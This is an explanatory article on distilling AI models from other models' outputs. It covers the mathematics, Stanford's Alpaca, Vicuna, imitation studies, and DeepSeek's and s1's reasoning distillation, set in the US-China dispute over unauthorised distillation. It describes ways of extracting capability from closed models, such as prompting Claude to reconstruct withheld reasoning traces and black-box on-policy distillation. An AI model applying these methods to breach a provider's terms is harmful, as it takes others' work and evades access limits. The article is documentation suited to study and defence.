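# Training AI models on other models' outputs, and the dispute over it between the United States and China

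## How a model learns from another model's outputs

Distillation is a method of training one AI model on the outputs of another. Engineers call the model being trained the student and the other model the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable. Universities and companies all over the world use the method, often to produce a small, cheap model from a big, expensive one.

Distillation has also been in dispute between the United States and China since 2025. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sell access through an API, a paid interface through which a customer's program sends requests and gets replies without having a copy of the model. Their terms of use restrict customers from using those replies to build competing models. US companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing so covertly and on a large scale. Unauthorised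 distillation uses the same technique as any other distillation, but breaks a provider's terms of use or its limits on access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses the word "attacks" in its title, but describes distillation in general as legitimate and common, and notes that leading developers routinely apply it to their own models.

### From requests to a trained student

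Suppose a developer wants a small model that solves maths problems. The developer first collects perhaps a few hundred thousand problems, varied enough to cover what the student should learn. A program sends each problem to the teacher and stores the answer. The developer then filters the answers, because some will be wrong, some will break off halfway and many will be near-copies of each other, and a student will reproduce whatever is in its training data. Where the correct solution is known, a program can check the teacher's answer against it and discard the answer if it is wrong. The developer trains the student on the remaining problems and answers, then tests it on problems that were not in the training set.

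*On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives figures for such a run. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The training data was a public collection of problems with answers by QwQ-32B, a larger model. After training on 400,000 of these problems, the student solved 60% of AIME'24, a problem set from an American school mathematics competition. Progress had slowed after the first 50,000 to 100,000 problems, and from then on each doubling of the data raised the score by about the same amount. Extrapolating from this trend, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems, five times as many.

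### Softened probabilities

Training one model on another's outputs is an older idea than chatbots. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) wanted to run accurate models on devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. The most accurate systems at the time were ensembles, large groups of models that pool their predictions. The researchers compressed an ensemble into one small, fast model, usually with little loss of accuracy. According to *KDFP* (2026), the ensemble produced synthetic data and the small model trained on it.

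*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the name "distillation" and its standard mathematics. The paper starts from the idea that a trained model's output contains more than its answer. An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels are informative too. For example, it might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student model trained on all these probabilities can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

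Language models work in the same way, one token at a time. A token is the unit in which they read and write, about three quarters of an English word. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution.

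To complete the sentence "She poured the tea into the ...", the teacher might give "cup" a score of 5, "mug" a 3 and "bucket" a 1, with no other candidates.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| mug | 3 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| bucket | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both columns rank the words in the same order and in principle contain the same information, but the student learns more of it at temperature 2. At temperature 1, "cup" gets nearly all the probability, so the difference between "mug" and "bucket" hardly affects the student's error. At temperature 2, that difference affects the error more, and the student learns more clearly that "mug" is a decent second choice and "bucket" a poor one.

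For each token, training changes the student's score in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's. If a student starts by giving "cup", "mug" and "bucket" a probability of one third each, training it on the bare answer "cup" lowers the scores of "mug" and "bucket" equally. Training it on the teacher's probabilities instead lowers the score of "bucket" about 1.5 times as much as that of "mug" at temperature 1, and about 2.7 times as much at temperature 2.

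In full, the student minimises a sum of two terms, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(y, P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. The other term is the ordinary training error on the correct answer $y$, computed at temperature 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues mostly got their best results by giving the ordinary term a much lower weight. Raising the temperature shrinks the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of roughly $T^2$, so the loss multiplies the KL term by $T^2$ to compensate.

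Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, the teacher, on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities at temperature 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. Once they had corrected a bias against that answer, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

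Raising the temperature isn't always worthwhile. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Apple, found that a temperature of 1 produced the best students for language models trained on general web text.

### When the teacher supplies only text

All of this assumes that the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities, but an API customer usually can't. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its APIs, lists the probabilities of the tokens in a reply as an option that is off by default, and warns that newer reasoning models may not support every option. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer quotes an error message from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Others in the thread got some probabilities from particular versions with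 reasoning switched off. The standard methods also compare probabilities token by token, which, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

That leaves the text. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, calls this the practical reality with teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude. The usual substitute for matching probabilities is supervised fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on example requests and answers that it learns to reproduce. For a request $x$ and a teacher's answer consisting of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the student minimises

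$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability the student gives to the next token of the teacher's answer. In the tea example, the teacher writes "cup" and the student's developer sees "cup". A student that gave the word a probability of one third has an error of 1.10; one that gave it 0.87 has an error of 0.14. "Mug" and "bucket" don't appear anywhere.

The teacher's text still carries information about its probabilities, because the text is sampled from them. If the teacher completes that sentence a hundred times, it will write "cup" about 87 times, "mug" about 12 times and "bucket" once or twice. According to Thinking Machines Lab, training on sampled text aims at the same target as training on the full probabilities. It is less efficient, because each answer reveals only one draw per token, so the student's developer needs more answers. A developer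 who buys them through an API has to send more requests and pay for more tokens, which also creates more traffic for the provider to notice.

Stanford used this simple procedure to train Alpaca, a 2023 chatbot, and researchers still use the procedure as a baseline for newer methods. Its best-known weakness is that the student may copy the teacher's tone and confidence without matching its accuracy.

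### Reasoning traces, grades and corrections

A teacher can supply reasoning traces as well as finished answers. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. For a difficult problem, the answer alone may be a single number, while the trace also shows the student how to reach it. The training is the same supervised fine-tuning as before, with a longer text to reproduce. Experiments by DeepSeek and by the group behind a model called s1 made the approach famous in early 2025.

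Providers know that reasoning traces are valuable for training. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, states that customers get at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, written by a different model, and that no setting returns the original. On several models, a request to spell out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. A distiller can still ask for a reconstruction. Anthropic describes prompts that gave Claude a completed response and asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind it. A student model can be trained on this reconstruction whether or not it matches what Claude actually did.

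A teacher can also act as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. A program can score a sum or a piece of code by checking it, but it can't easily score a summary or a business plan, so developers usually train a separate scoring model, called a reward model, on human judgements. A strong teacher can do this scoring instead. The developer sends it the student's attempt with a rubric, a list of criteria, and gets back a grade. Anthropic reports having also seen this use, along with requests meant to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Because the student learns from the grades and doesn't imitate the teacher's writing, it need not sound like its teacher.

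The remaining use is to correct the student's own outputs, known as on-policy distillation. A student that trains on a teacher's answers sees only situations the teacher gets into. When it later writes on its own and makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it is in a situation its training never covered, and its errors accumulate. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then computes its own probabilities at each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over the students, the improvement was 2.1 times as large as with older distillation methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

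Thinking Machines Lab compares three ways of training a model to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only whether you won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves. In one of the lab's examples, the answer to a question depends on ice cubes melting in a frying pan, but a small model treats the question as pure arithmetic. Scoring its response with a larger model's probabilities penalises the words where the small model starts to go wrong. The wrong final answer is hardly penalised, because it follows from the earlier words. A simple right-or-wrong score would instead penalise the final answer and not the words where the error began.

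In its original form, the method needs the teacher's probabilities. This matters for the dispute because developers of closed models mostly withhold them. Researchers have been working on versions that need only the teacher's text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In its adversarial approach, a second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student learns to make that harder. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead derives rubrics from several teacher answers to the same request and applies them to the student's latest attempts.

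### Why it is a shortcut

Anthropic argues that distillation lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, has to find out which methods work. It tries training recipes that fail, pays people to write and rate answers, builds tasks, and runs long stretches of reinforcement learning in which most attempts teach the model little. The finished model's answers reflect the results of this work, so another developer can pay for those answers and train a student model on them without repeating the failed attempts.

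Training on a teacher model's outputs is more efficient partly because the student learns more from each example. A teacher's worked solution gives the student feedback at every token, while a right-or-wrong score at the end of a long solution doesn't show which step went wrong.

Thinking Machines Lab reports the best public figures, which come from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team took a small model that had already learned from a teacher model's text and tried two ways of improving it.

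| Further training | AIME'24 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a better model in a tenth of the computing time. The 1,800 hours it took do not include training the teacher model, which the team already had. Counting that time would shrink or eliminate the advantage.

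That factor of ten does not apply to the accusations against Chinese companies, because the Qwen team owned its teacher and could read its probabilities. For plain imitation of text, Thinking Machines Lab estimates that getting from 60% to 70% by adding more of the teacher's answers would take roughly as much computing as reinforcement learning does. The early gains from copying take much less computing than the later ones. A distiller who sees only text may or may not save computing, but reliably avoids the work of discovery, meaning the failed runs, the human ratings and the months spent finding out what works.

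Distillation also requires a student model that is already capable, with most of its general knowledge in place from earlier training on huge amounts of text. A few hundred thousand answers can teach the student how to use that knowledge but can't replace it. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the student's attempts are good enough for feedback to be useful, and they gave their own students supervised training first. The developer still has to run the training, which takes many advanced chips for a large model. The teacher can pass on only what the developer asks it about, so the developer needs to know which skills to target and write tasks that bring them out.

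*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher can do something that the student's training did not already cover. It is not enough for the teacher to score higher on tests. As teachers for a student from the same model family, a model with 7 billion parameters could be practically indistinguishable from one with 1.5 billion.

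### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues provided stronger evidence for the cost argument. They trained teacher and student models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They measured this by cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that comes next in real text. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured values.

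Distillation beat ordinary training on human text only when the student's data or computing budget was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses that justified building it. Given enough data, ordinary training always caught up. If the budget also had to cover training a teacher that would produce only one student, ordinary training always did better.

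Their accounting makes the second condition plain. The total computing cost is approximately

$$\underbrace{3F(N_S)\,D_S}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{\delta_1 F(N_T)\,D_S}_{\text{running the teacher}} + \underbrace{3\,\delta_2 F(N_T)\,D_T}_{\text{training the teacher}}$$

where $F(N)$ is the work a model with $N$ parameters does to process one token, $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the numbers of tokens on which student and teacher train, and each $\delta$ is 1 if the developer has to bear that cost and 0 if not. A company that distils its own flagship has already paid the last term and can spread it over many students and customers. An outsider who distils through an API never pays it at all, except for whatever share the provider builds into its prices. The middle term turns into the API bill.

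The study also measured the capacity gap. A better teacher makes a better student up to a point, but beyond it the student gets worse because the teacher's predictions become too hard for it to model. A weak student therefore does not necessarily gain from the best available teacher, which is another reason distillation favours developers who already have strong models. Students also sometimes outperformed their teachers, so a teacher's ability does not strictly limit its student's.

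These results don't apply directly to the disputed cases. Busbridge and colleagues trained their models from scratch on general web text, with full access to the teacher's probabilities. A company that collects API replies fine-tunes an existing model on their text, usually for particular skills such as programming. The thresholds will be different in that case and can't be calculated from the study.

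### Copying answers and copying the model

Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, though public argument often confuses the two. The weights are the learned parameters, and together with the code that runs them they make up the model. Someone who breaks into a company's systems and copies the weights gets every ability the original has, including those nobody thought to ask about. With suitable hardware, the thief can run the model at once without training a student model, and can also retrain it or remove its safeguards.

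A distiller gets none of that, because the weights stay on the provider's servers. The distiller collects text from the model and uses it to train a student that approximates the teacher on the kinds of request the text covers. Hinton and colleagues wrote that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, but that it can also be seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different network can learn. So guarding the weights, however well, does not prevent distillation, because each answer the provider sells is a sample of that mapping.

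Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download, run and retrain, subject to a licence. Someone who trains such a model further is building on a copy that the developer chose to release. An open-weight model can also serve as a teacher, and is technically better for this than a closed model of equal ability because its user can read every probability it computes. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments used open-weight Qwen models as both teacher and student. A developer can also download one company's open weights and fine-tune them on answers from another company's closed model, in which case only the second step raises the question of unauthorised distillation.

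## Stanford's Alpaca: a chatbot copied for under 600 dollars

On 13 March 2023, Stanford University announced Alpaca, a chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA 7B on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LLaMA 7B had 7 billion parameters, and Meta had released it to researchers earlier that year. Text-davinci-003 was a commercial model of the GPT-3.5 generation. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Alpaca* that academics wanted to study why chatbots state falsehoods or produce toxic text, but had no easily accessible model that came close to text-davinci-003.

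LLaMA had learned to predict the next word of internet text, so it might continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. To turn it into a chatbot, the team needed thousands of instructions with good answers, which are slow and expensive for people to write.

### 52,000 examples from 175

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had already found a way to get a language model to write most of them. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a worked example. A program then picked eight instructions from this pool, six written by humans and two by the model in earlier rounds, and asked the model for similar ones. The model also wrote an answer for each new instruction and, where the task needed one, an input such as a text to summarise. The program discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones or that mentioned pictures or graphs.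 It added the rest to the pool and repeated the process until there were 52,445 instructions.

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples from the data and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this data, which it had generated itself, still raised its score on a test of unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 points. OpenAI's own instruction-following version of GPT-3 scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues noted that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, which was apparently enough to teach GPT-3 how to respond to an instruction.

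That experiment trained GPT-3 on its own outputs. Wang and colleagues also tried having the stronger text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers, and the model trained on those did 10% better. The Stanford team had text-davinci-003 write the instructions as well. According to the project's documentation, reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the team also asked for 20 instructions per request and only one example of each, which made the process much cheaper. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which would cost less than $100 at most cloud providers.

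These figures leave out the largest expense, which was training LLaMA 7B, the model Alpaca was built on. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of a later chatbot, puts that training at 82,000 GPU hours. Fine-tuning the model to make Alpaca took 24 GPU hours. Tatsunori Hashimoto, a faculty member on the project, attributed much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA and called the base model "a key bottleneck" in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

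### A tie with the teacher

The team's five students compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which answer. They used test instructions from Wang and colleagues, which covered everyday tasks like writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons, and text-davinci-003, its teacher model, won 89.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had built one of the two models and looked only at single replies, not at longer conversations. The tasks were also fairly easy. LMSYS pointed out that the best chatbots could answer them so well that people struggled to tell the chatbots apart. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be too small and too narrow. They also found that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which was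 replaced as capital in 1974. Its answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003.

### Licence and withdrawal

The team prohibited commercial use of Alpaca and gave three reasons: LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms of use forbade using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. A research model that nobody may sell arguably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but the team also published its data and code, which others could use to build a model that does. The Stanford Daily quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, as calling a restriction on selling such imitations "a legal prospect that's never been tested".

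Stanford took down Alpaca's public demo on 21 March, eight days after the announcement. The team cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and thought the demo had mostly served its purpose of making the research known. It did not cite OpenAI's terms as a reason. The data and code stayed online, so others could still repeat the work.

### Copies of the copy

Others soon copied Alpaca. Willison (2023), in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*, reported on 16 March that the cloud company Replicate had trained its own Alpaca and published instructions. Willison also noted that the whole training set was a 21.7 MB file, small enough to attach to an email. Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, released a version called Alpaca-LoRA. Its project page said it could run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card that sold for $55. By early April, more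 than 2,400 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had copied the Alpaca code, and by May 2025 the number had passed 4,000.

The Stanford team eventually released Alpaca's weights too, but only as their difference from LLaMA's. A user must already have LLaMA's weights to reconstruct Alpaca from the files on Hugging Face's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* page.

Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, mostly from American universities, collected about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted them, so they didn't need to buy answers from OpenAI. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the conversations in a day, for about $300. Collecting data this way creates no unusual traffic for a provider to notice, because ordinary users sent all the requests.

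LMSYS announced that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, the developers put 80 questions to both chatbots and had GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, mark each answer out of ten. Vicuna's marks added up to 638 and ChatGPT's to 693, a ratio of 92%. This ratio doesn't mean that Vicuna could do 92% of what ChatGPT could. GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions, and LMSYS warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of maths and programming. LMSYS also called the test "fun and non-scientific", but people repeated the figure more widely than the caveat.

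Improving a dataset like Alpaca's took little more than a better teacher model. The later dataset *Alpaca-gpt4* keeps Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and replaces the answers with new ones from GPT-4. By August 2023, distillation was so common that *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, compared its model specifically with LLaMA-based models that did not rely on distillation.

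### What the students had learned

Many people in the technology industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage left. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this. Seven of the eight researchers had worked on Koala, another chatbot in the style of Alpaca and Vicuna, so they were hardly hostile to the method.

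The researchers trained student models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT text. Most of the text covered a broad range of topics and came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers in a public research dataset and 10,000 examples from chat servers. For a narrower dataset, they had ChatGPT write and answer 6,000 short factual questions. About 70 paid raters then compared the student models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which.

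The raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But their ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added imitation data, and the automatic tests were much less flattering. On school and university exam questions, programming tasks and factual questions, the students that had trained on the broad data did no better than plain LLaMA, and sometimes did worse. The scores on Natural Questions, the factual test, show the difference between broad and narrow data:

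| Further training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one, with far fewer examples than the broad data.

Some of the decline with broad data may be due to format. The test counts only exact matches with the expected answer, and a student model that has learned to chat may put a correct answer inside a paragraph, where it would not count. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict of this kind between conversational training data and the tests. This explanation is less convincing for the exam questions, which were multiple choice.

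The raters missed the problem because the student models' answers sounded right. Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely those answers resembled ChatGPT's. To get a rough upper limit, they also asked ChatGPT every question twice and compared its two sets of answers.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
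| Writes a summary where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, ChatGPT and the student model both answered a question about two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had trouble choosing between them.

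Style transfers first, probably because nearly all of the tens of thousands of training answers demonstrate ChatGPT's tone and layout, while any particular fact may appear once or never. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA had also learned from about a trillion tokens, more than 6,000 times the largest imitation set. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from that earlier training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring out what it already knows. They also warned that a student that learns to repeat facts it doesn't know may be learning to guess. But the students also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

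### Style, skills and facts

Later research has supported the finding about style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that improvements in format levelled off after about 100.

They also showed that an AI judge can strongly prefer the less accurate model. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On a maths test, the chat model solved 14.7% of the problems and the maths model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing their answers to these problems, preferred the chat model's in 84% of cases and the maths model's in fewer than 1%. The claims for Alpaca and Vicuna were based on preferences like these.

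Later work contradicts the broader conclusion that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little or nothing to a model's abilities. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy in maths, programming and multi-step questions kept rising long after the models had learned the right format. Their maths examples came from a public dataset rather than a stronger model, so this is evidence about fine-tuning in general. Training on reasoning traces has since produced large gains in distilled models too. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters went from under 1% to over 50% on grade-school maths. Gudibande and colleagues had cautioned that better ways of choosing questions, or using the teacher for reinforcement learning, might produce different results.

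Facts are still harder to pass on than skills. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested the two separately, using random tables as made-up facts that a model could only memorise. Some teacher models knew extra tables, and others had learned to combine known tables in more complicated calculations. The students were trained by on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts. They solved 79% of calculations with a structure they had never seen, compared with under 1% for a control group, but answered only 13% of questions about the new tables.

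The cause was the training objective. The method usually uses reverse KL, which weights each error by the student's probabilities. A student that hasn't learned a fact gives the right answer almost no probability, so reverse KL barely penalizes it for missing that answer. When Tang and Yang used forward KL, which weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, recall rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

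Training on a teacher's text, as the Stanford team did, works towards that second objective. Alpaca's method can therefore pass on facts, provided the developer asks the teacher about them, which fits the success of the 6,000 factual questions. But He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that forward KL improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts when they applied it to a model already trained on a great deal of text. By then the student had learned most of the facts its teacher predicted with confidence, and the teacher gave only weak guidance on the rest.

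Later research also supports the importance of the base model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) found that adding a few kilobytes of information could be enough to make a pre-trained model perform strongly in maths or translation, which is only possible if the model already has most of the ability. In the 2023 study, moving to a larger LLaMA helped far more than adding ChatGPT answers. Gudibande and colleagues expected that a developer whose base model was as good as the teacher's could easily copy the teacher's behaviour. No university had such a base model in 2023, but some of the companies that US developers later accused had strong base models of their own.

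## Copying step-by-step reasoning: DeepSeek's small models and s1

The answers Alpaca learned from were short, and much of what a student model learns from such data is how an answer should sound. Distillation became more powerful with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) traces the new wave of distillation to models that let users see their reasoning traces, such as Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1.

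A problem from the 2024 AIME competition shows why the traces matter. Two players take turns removing either one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. For how many pile sizes up to 2,024 can the second player always win? A student model trained only on the answer, 809, doesn't learn how to find it. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) prints a shortened version of one model's solution, which works through small piles, finds that the first player loses with 2, 5, 7, 10 or 12 counters, and uses the pattern to count the cases. A student that trains on many such traces can learn the procedure and apply it to other problems. A developer who knows the answer can also discard any trace that doesn't end in 809, though a trace with faulty steps may still reach the right number by luck.

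*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much reasoning traces help a student model that carries out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of test tasks when trained on the teacher's full traces and 33.6% when trained without them. Cutting off each passage of reasoning after 500 characters was worse than removing it (31.0%), perhaps because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through.

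### DeepSeek's six small models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI soon accused of distilling OpenAI's models, released R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek attributes R1's reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning. During this training, a precursor, R1-Zero, had no worked solutions to imitate and was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

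DeepSeek then tested whether much smaller models could get this ability by copying. It took a version of R1 from partway through training, had it attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts. Where a simple rule couldn't check an answer, another DeepSeek model compared it with the known solution. DeepSeek also threw out attempts that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

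Creating this data took 5,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek priced at $10,000. Turning the base model into R1-Zero and R1 through reinforcement learning and other training took about 142,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek had already used the 800,000 examples to train R1, so reusing them for smaller models added almost no cost.

The students were four Qwen models from Alibaba and two Llama models from Meta. DeepSeek trained them only with supervised fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples. The table compares them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

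| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o only on maths and on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. It was far behind on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek called it remarkable that a model of this size could outperform the best closed models, but its comparison left out o1.

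The more informative experiment compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 512 attempts at problems, for a total of over five million attempts. That copy scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled copy scored 72.6%. The distilled copy also scored higher in science (62.1% to 55.0%) and programming (57.2% to 40.2%).

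DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, while a small model that relies on reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still do worse. It also concluded that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. These conclusions are compatible because distillation requires someone to train a strong teacher first. In DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on AIME problems, and the method started to work only with larger models. A small student can therefore learn from solutions it would have had little chance of finding by trial and error.

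The comparison doesn't include R1's own training in the resources used to produce the distilled model. It also doesn't show the best performance a distilled model can reach, since DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve these models substantially.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the material and does not ban distillation. Researchers elsewhere could therefore train on R1's traces without the contractual problem that Alpaca's developers had with OpenAI, and many did.

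### A thousand examples

Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford or the University of Washington, wanted the simplest method that would work. One of them, Tatsunori Hashimoto, had worked on Alpaca. The team collected 59,029 questions, mostly competition maths, and sent each one to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned the reasoning trace along with the answer.

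They then cut the set to 1,000 examples. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They chose from the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces because they assumed that harder problems need more thinking.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about seven GPU hours, which would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own, slightly different chips.

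| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with extra thinking time | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
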